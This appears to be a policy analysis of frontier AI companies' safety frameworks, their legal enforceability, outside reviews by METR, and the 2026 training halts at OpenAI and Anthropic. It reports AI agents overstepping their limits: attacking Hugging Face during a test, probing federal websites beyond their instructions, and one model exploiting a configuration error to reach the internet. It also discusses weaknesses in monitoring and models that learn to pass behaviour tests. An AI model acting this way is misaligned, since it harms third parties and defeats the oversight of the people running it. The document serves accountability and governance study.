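On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks. Anthropic made a similar division in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy.

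Companies have good practical reasons for keeping two documents. OpenAI explains that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. The framework can therefore cover a distilled model that the law doesn't. A company can also try changes to a voluntary policy without checking each one against several statutes.

But the division also limits what a company can be sued for. California can punish a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, and OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework is that document. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework probably falls outside the duty to comply.

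One such promise is OpenAI's pledge to halt development at the Critical level. The corresponding passage in its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, says instead that OpenAI won't deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk until it has reduced that risk, and OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The framework also applies to internal models only "in some cases", when a model might get around the company's oversight. Anthropic's Risk Reports, its roadmap and its two remaining promises to delay a model all belong to its voluntary policy.

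SB 53 still has some effect on these voluntary promises, because it bans a developer from making false statements, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. California could sue a company that announced it had met a safety goal when it knew it hadn't. But a company that sincerely promises to pause and later changes its mind hasn't made a false statement, so the ban wouldn't apply.

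A prosecutor could argue that the voluntary policy is part of the framework that SB 53 requires. The law defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks, and OpenAI writes that its two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". The company would reply that it had clearly identified which document it published to comply with the law, and a court would have to decide.

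| Commitment | Does a law enforce it in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI won't deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk (Frontier Governance Framework) | Yes, for models the law covers, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable |
| OpenAI will halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards (Preparedness Framework) | Probably not |
| Anthropic will delay a highly capable model in two situations (Responsible Scaling Policy) | Probably not |
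| Anthropic reports that it has met a roadmap goal | Only if the report is materially false or misleading |
| Six companies will hire outside auditors by 31 December (White House accord) | No |
| A developer reports a critical safety incident | Yes, even if it never promised to |

### California's suit against OpenAI

Developers can be sued for more than breaking their frameworks. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The state alleges, but has yet to prove, that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

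The allegation concerns whether OpenAI took enough care, not just whether it kept its promises. SB 53 largely leaves developers to decide how much care to take, but it preserves duties under other laws, so complying with it doesn't protect a company from a claim that it was careless. If California wins on that point, a developer could keep every promise in its framework and still be liable for harm it should have foreseen.

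After such a ruling, a company that had listed a danger in its framework would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. That might tempt companies to list fewer dangers, but it would also give them a strong reason to act on those they did list. If the state loses, developers may conclude that they have little to fear beyond the fines in SB 53, at least when an incident injures nobody.

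### The dispute over stronger law

None of the three state laws requires the government to test a model before its release or lets an official block one because it is dangerous. The EU comes closer, because Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. In 2026, three American developers proposed that the United States go further than its states have, though they disagreed about how far.

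OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body, to evaluate frontier models before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security + Technology analysis of the blueprint, Khan (2026) points out that CAISI couldn't block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without a test result. The test would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff and equipment to keep up with new models. The blueprint would also make developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, but it doesn't define "severe risk" or explain how the liability would work.

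Anthropic published its own framework eight days later, along with an essay by Amodei. The framework proposed a system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail their tests. This power would apply only to deployment, so a company could keep training a model that it wasn't allowed to sell. Amodei, who opposes a complete halt to AI development, called in November for legal speed limits on the use of new models to build their successors, as well as audits and evaluators who work inside the companies, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

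Microsoft's proposal comes closest to a power to halt development. The company's *AI Safety Can’t Wait*, published in December 2026, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and for graduated limits on AI systems that do AI research by themselves. It also calls for legislators to create emergency powers in advance. These would begin with requests for information and extra tests, and could go as far as restricting a developer's access to the computing power it needs to train models.

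One objection to all three proposals is that their cost falls most heavily on the smallest companies they cover. If audits and tests cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it on them, while a company with $50 billion would spend 0.01%. Khan calls OpenAI's version a "tollbooth" at the point where a start-up tries to reach the frontier. A revenue threshold can exempt start-ups, but then a dangerous model from a small company goes untested. If the government paid for the tests, both problems would be avoided. Khan suggests that government-run assessments could also be faster and more independent than those run by a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess.

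The other main objection is that American developers would lose time to Chinese ones. This is a weaker argument against testing than against speed limits. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and a test takes 30 days. Every American model would come out a month late, cutting the lead to five months, but the lead wouldn't keep shrinking because the companies could train their next models during the tests. With a speed limit that requires a 75-day wait before a model may help build its successor, the delays could add up with each generation. After three generations, the companies might have lost more than seven months, and so their whole lead, unless they found other useful work to do during the waits or China slowed down too. Delays matter less between American companies, which Amodei describes as "rarely more than a few months apart", because the law would delay them all equally.

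The companies also disagree about what should happen to the state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to override them with a federal law that copies their main requirements. Amodei wrote in November that a federal bill should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, although the bill Anthropic had drafted earlier in the autumn would reportedly have overridden significant parts of state law. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes how the White House has also tried to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding.

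SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Khan warns that Congress could override the state laws years before CAISI has worked out how to test for dangers such as loss of control. In the interim, a developer that broke its own framework might face no fine in California and no working federal test.

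## How to check whether a commitment was kept

Before anyone can fine or criticise a developer for breaking a promise, someone has to establish what the developer did. The method is much the same for a law, a joint pledge and a company's own framework. The first step is to restate the promise as an act that an outsider would recognise, and the second is to look for evidence of that act. If there is none, the next step is to try to work out whether the company failed to act or only failed to publish. The last step is to find out who did the checking and who gave them their evidence.

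### One promise, from wording to score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) applied this method to the eight promises companies made to the Biden administration beginning in July 2023. It split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024.

In one of the vaguest promises, the companies undertook to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", along with advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Because "empowering" can't be observed, Wang and colleagues required a company to identify such a team and to show in its documents that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

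The researchers searched each company's own publications, including policies, research papers and the documents released with its models, and used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. Two of them scored every indicator separately, giving a source and a quotation for each score. Google and Inflection earned one point because they had built trust and safety assessments into their launch preparations and authorised their teams to block malicious users. OpenAI did not earn that point, but it earned the other three under the same promise, for a score of 75%. Its overall score of 25 points out of 30, or 83%, was the highest of any company.

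OpenAI scored zero because the search found no document showing that its safety staff had power, though they may have had it. A point is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a company could describe a powerful team in a blog post and routinely overrule it. Wang and colleagues gave credit for useful steps even when a company's other conduct undermined those steps. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

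### What the 2025 scores show

The average score was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. The Forum's members also build the most capable models and have the most to publish about them, so membership may not have caused their higher scores.

All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they also use to advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had shared non-public information with the government.

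The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the company scores it describes add up to 8 points out of a possible 48, which is 17%.) Eleven companies scored zero. A company's silence is weaker evidence about its conduct here than in any other area, because describing defences in detail could help a thief. But five companies disclosed something, so the other eleven probably could have too.

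The highest average score, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images. Half of the companies passed automatically because they made no models that produce either. The other eight averaged 84%. Readers of a table of such scores should check whether it counts commitments that didn't apply to a company as kept.

The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the scores. If both had guessed, each awarding the point half the time, they would have agreed on about 50%. The method is clearly better than guesswork, but the whole team still had to settle 117 disagreements, so small gaps between companies, such as OpenAI's single-point lead over Anthropic, mean little.

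The evidence stops on 31 December 2024, so the scores are not evidence of any company's conduct in 2026. There does not seem to be a later edition.

### Seoul's framework promise and the AI Safety Index

The central promise in the Seoul commitments is easier to check, because a company either has published a safety framework or hasn't. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, started a list of published frameworks in February 2025 and links to it from its *Updates* page. The page names Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, all of which signed at Seoul. In early 2026, GovAI counted twelve companies with frameworks, including Anthropic. Even if all twelve were signatories, at least eight of the twenty companies that eventually signed had no comparable framework a year after the deadline.

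A list like this can't show whether a company follows its framework, or whether it would hold back a model that exceeded its own thresholds.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in advanced AI development, has outside experts grade whole companies instead of single promises. The latest edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, appeared in July 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* lists its six categories, which cover how companies assess risks, share information and govern themselves, as well as their safety frameworks, the harms their models cause now and their work on existential safety.

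eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that none of the nine companies scored above a C+. On a scale modelled on American school grades, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Since the previous edition of the index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers.

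These grades measure companies against the reviewers' idea of good practice, so a low grade isn't evidence of a broken promise. A company that made only modest promises could keep them all and still get a D on the Index. The grades also depend on what companies disclose, because the reviewers work from public material and companies' answers to a survey. Fortune (2025) reported that only five of the eight companies in the December 2025 edition answered the survey.

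The reviewers for the 2026 edition concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This finding is firmer than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new texts.

### Late and missing documents in 2025

Dates are among the easiest things to check. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI all released models without the safety documents that outsiders expected at launch.

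| Model | Release | Safety document | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April, 22 days later | Google called the release experimental and said it had tested the model |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None of its own | OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August, 42 days later | None from the company; an adviser said it had tested for dangerous abilities |

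Whether these companies broke their commitments depends on what they had promised. In July 2023, Google and OpenAI promised to publish reports on significant new models. But as Wang and colleagues point out, the July commitments covered only models more powerful than the current industry frontier. The version that other companies signed in September covered any model more powerful than their own best existing model.

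OpenAI's explanation fits this wording fairly well, since GPT-4.1 was a cheaper model for programmers and OpenAI already had stronger ones. The explanation is less reassuring as a policy, because the company that would have to write the report also decides which models count as "frontier".

Google's case is weaker because its promise covered public releases, with no exception for experimental ones. It had introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model, and the public could use it from the first day. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments as well. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the British government's, had examined the model. If so, Google failed on disclosure rather than testing, but users still had the model for three weeks before they could read anything about the tests.

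xAI never signed the 2023 promises, so it can't have broken them over Grok 4. It did miss a deadline of its own. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said that a revised version would follow within three months. The new version came out on 20 August, 102 days late. The adviser who said that xAI had tested Grok 4 was Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, but for six weeks nobody outside could see the results.

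A large developer that released a model above the compute threshold without such a report today could face a fine in California.

### Lapses that Anthropic disclosed

Some failures become public only because the company admits them. In October 2024, Anthropic published the results of its first review of how well it had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It had been unclear about how and where to record changes to its provisional tests. In some tests, it might have got better results by using standard techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.

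Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. It had used the three days to improve the evaluations, the tests it substituted were more accurate than the provisional ones, and its models were still well short of the thresholds.

The late evaluations mattered least. Weak testing is more serious because it makes a model look safer than it is. If a model completes a dangerous task in 20% of its attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will usually see it fail, but a tester who allows ten independent attempts has about an 89% chance of seeing at least one success. Anthropic said its models were far from the thresholds, but it based this partly on tests it had just admitted could have been stronger. If the margin was wide enough, stronger tests wouldn't have changed the conclusion, and the company deserves some credit for raising a problem that outsiders could hardly have found.

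Anthropic disclosed a larger lapse in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not cover contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models between May 2025 and April 2026. A company knows more about its contractors than about the public, which limits the danger somewhat. But for eleven months, outsiders would have read about strong filters and had no way to learn about the gap. The lapse broke a promise only if that promise covered contractors' use as well as customers'.

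### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

A company can let outsiders look for such problems instead of relying on its own staff. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

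Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made the estimate. METR's team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

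On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on both the private and public versions of the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The two findings are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the danger is serious.

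The threshold is a doubled pace of AI progress. In public, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it said it was plausible that the overall speedup did exceed a factor of 2.

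From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of two. No available measurement is nearly precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording fairly summarized its best guess, but left out how close to the threshold and how uncertain that guess was. Only someone who had seen both the private report and the public wording could have pointed this out.

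The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), takes up the underlying question of how fast Anthropic is moving. Most of the team concluded that the company was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Their evidence included a score that combines many benchmarks:

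| Way of estimating the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Nearly every range in the table includes 2, so the benchmarks alone don't show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October, but called this judgement very uncertain. The assessment describes October, whereas the Risk Report covered models up to 15 July, so a rate of two in October doesn't prove that the company was wrong in the summer.

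METR researcher Ajeya Cotra goes further than the review. Based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, she says the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Neither her opinion nor the review's triggers anything under the policy, because Anthropic itself decides whether the threshold has been crossed.

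### What Anthropic could remove

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from both documents. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

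Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is serious, since a report meant to reduce the danger from fast AI research shouldn't teach competitors how to speed it up. But the same reason would justify hiding nearly anything interesting about how the company does research, and METR did not endorse it. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

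Halfway through the inspection, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, which shows that it could shorten its own inspection. METR had reached no conclusion on this division, so we don't know what it would have found.

Lighter reviews had fewer redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. An unredacted review isn't necessarily more thorough, because a reviewer who sees little confidential information has little to disclose.

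In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk from automated research was very low. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The claim had rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in so small a sample. METR said it would probably have disagreed if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence. It agreed largely because of what people had learned since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including from METR's own tests.

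### Why outside checks remain limited

The main limit on outside review is that companies decide what reviewers see. METR could ask Anthropic for anything, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR disclosed that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies, and it published its criticism anyway. This is reassuring about this review, but a less established evaluator might have been more reluctant to criticise.

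Companies also have reason to be cautious about sharing secrets with outsiders, since each outsider who holds them gives thieves another target. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

Few people can do this work, which also makes checking difficult. Anthropic wants evaluators who have expertise in frontier models and own no shares in the company, but AI companies hire many of the people who qualify. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

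Staffing regular outside reviews is possible. METR's work at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. If each of the six companies in the White House accord needed four reviews of that size a year, covering different dangers, that would take about 660 person-weeks, or roughly 14 people working full-time. Reviewing every danger each quarter would take nearly 60 people. Money is probably not the obstacle, since METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It is much harder to find 60 people who understand frontier training and neither work for a developer nor hope to.

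METR used to reject the label of auditor, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. METR has since gained far more access, but there is still no agreed standard to audit against. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model can do well on a test of good behaviour because its training taught it to pass such tests. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but whether the risk is "low" is still a matter of judgement.

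Outside checks also arrive late. METR's verdict on the models of 15 July came out 113 days later, after Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Sometimes the system under review has also changed by then. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones affecting systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

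### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can often see what an outside evaluator can't, but they depend on the company for their jobs. In early October 2026, news came out that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The initial reports were about confidential information allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). On 8 October the three published an open letter denying that they had mishandled anything sensitive.

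*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

Korbak reported being told that the reason for the firing was how Korbak had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

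Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an investigator, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly because the disclosure was embarrassing. Outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth without seeing the policy and the messages, and OpenAI has legitimate reasons not to publish all of them.

The dismissals may affect what other employees are willing to say, regardless of who was right. The three wrote that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly about safety. That is their impression, and they are parties to the dispute. Still, an employee who isn't sure what is safe to tell an invited evaluator will probably say less, and METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an evaluator relies on interviews. California's whistleblower law offers limited protection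 here because it doesn't cover reports to an outside tester.

The researchers wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, asking the company to keep its promise to allow third-party safety monitors inside it. The Safety and Security Committee, which is a committee of the board, could ask an outside investigator to read the messages and the policy and publish a finding.

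## How to judge whether a commitment changed development

A company can keep a promise, and an outside reviewer can confirm that it did, without the promise having changed anything. Suppose a company promises two weeks of safety tests before every release. If it already spends the last two weeks preparing the launch, and can run the tests at the same time, its models come out on the same day as before. To find out whether a commitment had an effect, readers have to compare what the company did with what it would probably have done anyway. Five questions help:

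1. What would have happened without the commitment?
2. Did a written threshold trigger the action, or did something else, such as an accident?
3. What did the action cost the company?
4. Which stage did the company hold back: training, internal use or release?
5. Did rivals slow down too?

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the commitment, but a rough calculation shows why the trigger is so informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious accident would lead 90% of companies with a written pause rule to stop training, and 60% of companies without one. Out of 100 companies with the rule, 90 would stop, but 60 of those would have stopped anyway. The rule made the difference in 30 of the 90 cases, or a third. If *p* is the chance that a company stops with the rule and *r* is the chance that it stops without it, the rule accounts for this share of the stops:

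(p − r)/p

The formula assumes the rule never makes a company less likely to stop. Now suppose a company's own tests showed that a model had crossed a threshold, but there had been no accident. If 90% of companies with a rule would stop, but only 10% of those without one would, the rule accounts for 89% of the stops among companies that have it. A pause after an accident is therefore much weaker evidence that a commitment worked than a pause after such a test result.

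The stage at which a commitment delays development matters because an early delay can disappear before release. Suppose pretraining takes three months and the chips for reinforcement learning are busy until April. Pretraining that starts in early November ends in early February, and if it starts six weeks later, it ends in mid-March. The model waits for the chips either way, so the release date is the same. The stage also determines which dangers a delay reduces. Delaying a release keeps the model from the public, but it doesn't stop thieves from stealing the weights beforehand or the model from breaking out of a test.

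### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

A written threshold can change what a company builds without delaying its release. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for help with biological weapons. As a precaution, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which required stronger safeguards against misuse and theft, including stronger misuse filters. Anthropic put these measures into force on 22 May, the day it released the model, and there is no known delay to the release.

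The policy probably made a difference here. A written threshold triggered the filters, and no accident had forced Anthropic to add them. Karnofsky credits the policy with the filters. He is an insider, but he also led the rewrite that dropped the policy's pause commitment, so he isn't defending every part of it.

OpenAI took similar steps a month later. As its models approached the High threshold for biology in June 2025, it set out plans to strengthen safeguards, expand testing, bring in outside experts and add security controls, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Two companies with written biology thresholds did much the same thing within weeks of each other, which suggests that the thresholds mattered. But both companies' models were also advancing in similar ways, and OpenAI could have been following Anthropic.

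If a commitment doesn't delay a model's release, it may have made the company prepare the safeguards early, or the company may have changed the standard to fit its schedule. Both may be true of Anthropic's ASL-3. The filters took months of work, but Anthropic also made the security standard easier to meet eight days before putting it into force, by excluding more insiders from the threats it had to cover.

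### OpenAI's halts in August 2026

Two separate events slowed OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In July, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, OpenAI's models broke into the infrastructure of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited and secure way to run code fairly quickly, then decided for each kind of work whether it could safely resume.

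On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches this threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also does so if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

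At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI told Axios that it would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a wider slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Meanwhile, it was using smaller runs to study how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It gave Astra, the Hugging Face attack and rapid progress in its own research as reasons.

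The dates and the scope of each measure help to show what triggered it:

| What OpenAI held back | Most likely trigger |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI acted before it tested Astra |
| Work on Astra that fell short of the new security controls | The Critical threshold |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks | Both, according to OpenAI |
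| The largest reinforcement learning run | Both, plus a new demand for evidence of alignment |

The framework deserves clear credit for the restrictions on Astra. OpenAI says another rule, that Astra must be monitored whenever it uses tools, also dates from the Critical finding. The framework deserves less credit for the general pause, because it has no rule that stops work on models below the Critical level. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The Hugging Face attack also exposed a gap in the framework. The attack apparently came from models that OpenAI had not rated Critical, so the strictest rules didn't apply to them.

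OpenAI had pledged to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards, but work on Astra didn't fully stop. Some Astra training and tests already met the new controls and continued, while a significant number of other workloads were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI could reply that it announced its controls the day after the finding, and that it had not confirmed the Critical level, only failed to rule it out. But it also wrote that it had defined the stronger requirements over the weeks after the Hugging Face attack and had only started putting them in place. The threshold therefore affected the conditions under which work continued more than whether it continued.

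### What the August halts cost

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave a figure for only one item. It estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

OpenAI paused training at a bad time for its business. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, relays reports that the company's operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, and that some investors were disappointed with its growth compared with Anthropic's. A company that slows down under such pressure is more likely to mean it. But the same pressure can also give a company a reason to cite safety when it is really pausing because a training run has gone badly. 刘 reports that some people online suspected this, and that outsiders can hardly tell a real safety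 pause from an excuse.

The effect on Astra's release was limited. Sam Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later models. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI announced the finding. The finding therefore delayed the release by at most about four weeks. It may not have delayed it at all, but this can't be checked because OpenAI never published the original release date.

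The threshold affected what customers got. Horne (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* that Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and was harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (ITmedia NEWS, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the released version's cybersecurity uses to defence and planned to open the more advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, its programme for defenders.

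### The second halt in September

OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributes the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error in September to get limited internet access.

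The dates fit the second explanation better. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, so the halt must have started around 20 September, before the disclosure about federal websites. In both accounts, an incident triggered the halt, and neither mentions a capability threshold.

The halt covered internal use of OpenAI's most advanced systems as well as reinforcement learning, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, which also reports that the company barred internet access during frontier training. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reports that OpenAI also pulled the release of GPT-6.1 in late September over security worries. September's incidents therefore seem to have temporarily held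 back training, internal use and release, which the Critical finding had not clearly done.

### Anthropic's activated policy and its training delay

Anthropic had a written threshold for faster AI development. The Financial Times reported on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of that report, also cites CASRAI, a research administration organisation. According to CASRAI, Anthropic had changed its prospectus by 10 November from "may imminently meet" the threshold to "has met".

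This evidence is second-hand, and an AI wrote the Swedish article, with a human reviewer. But the change is plausible, since METR had just questioned Anthropic's public claim to be below the threshold. The change would also mean that Anthropic itself thinks it has crossed the threshold, which matters because the policy leaves that judgement to the company.

Crossing this threshold commits Anthropic to security research, closer monitoring and publication, but not to a pause. The policy still requires a delay in two situations, but neither seems to apply. Anthropic's American rivals are close behind it, and after the events at OpenAI over the summer, it would be hard to argue that every rival had its models under control.

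Anthropic delayed its next model anyway, and press accounts differ on what it delayed. Eadicicco reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Nolan's headline also refers to a release, but the article describes a delay in training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of Amodei's essay saying that Anthropic had "delayed the pretraining of our next model" from November to January, a wait of six weeks or more, so the six weeks apply to the start of training. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 that same month. Lotz also lists "pausing model launches" among Anthropic's voluntary practices, which may refer to earlier decisions such as holding back Mythos for four months.

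Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. The plan for the threshold that Anthropic had just crossed also covers security and alignment, so the policy may have influenced the decision. But Amodei did not mention the policy when he announced the delay, and he described the delay as a proactive choice.

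### How much six weeks is worth

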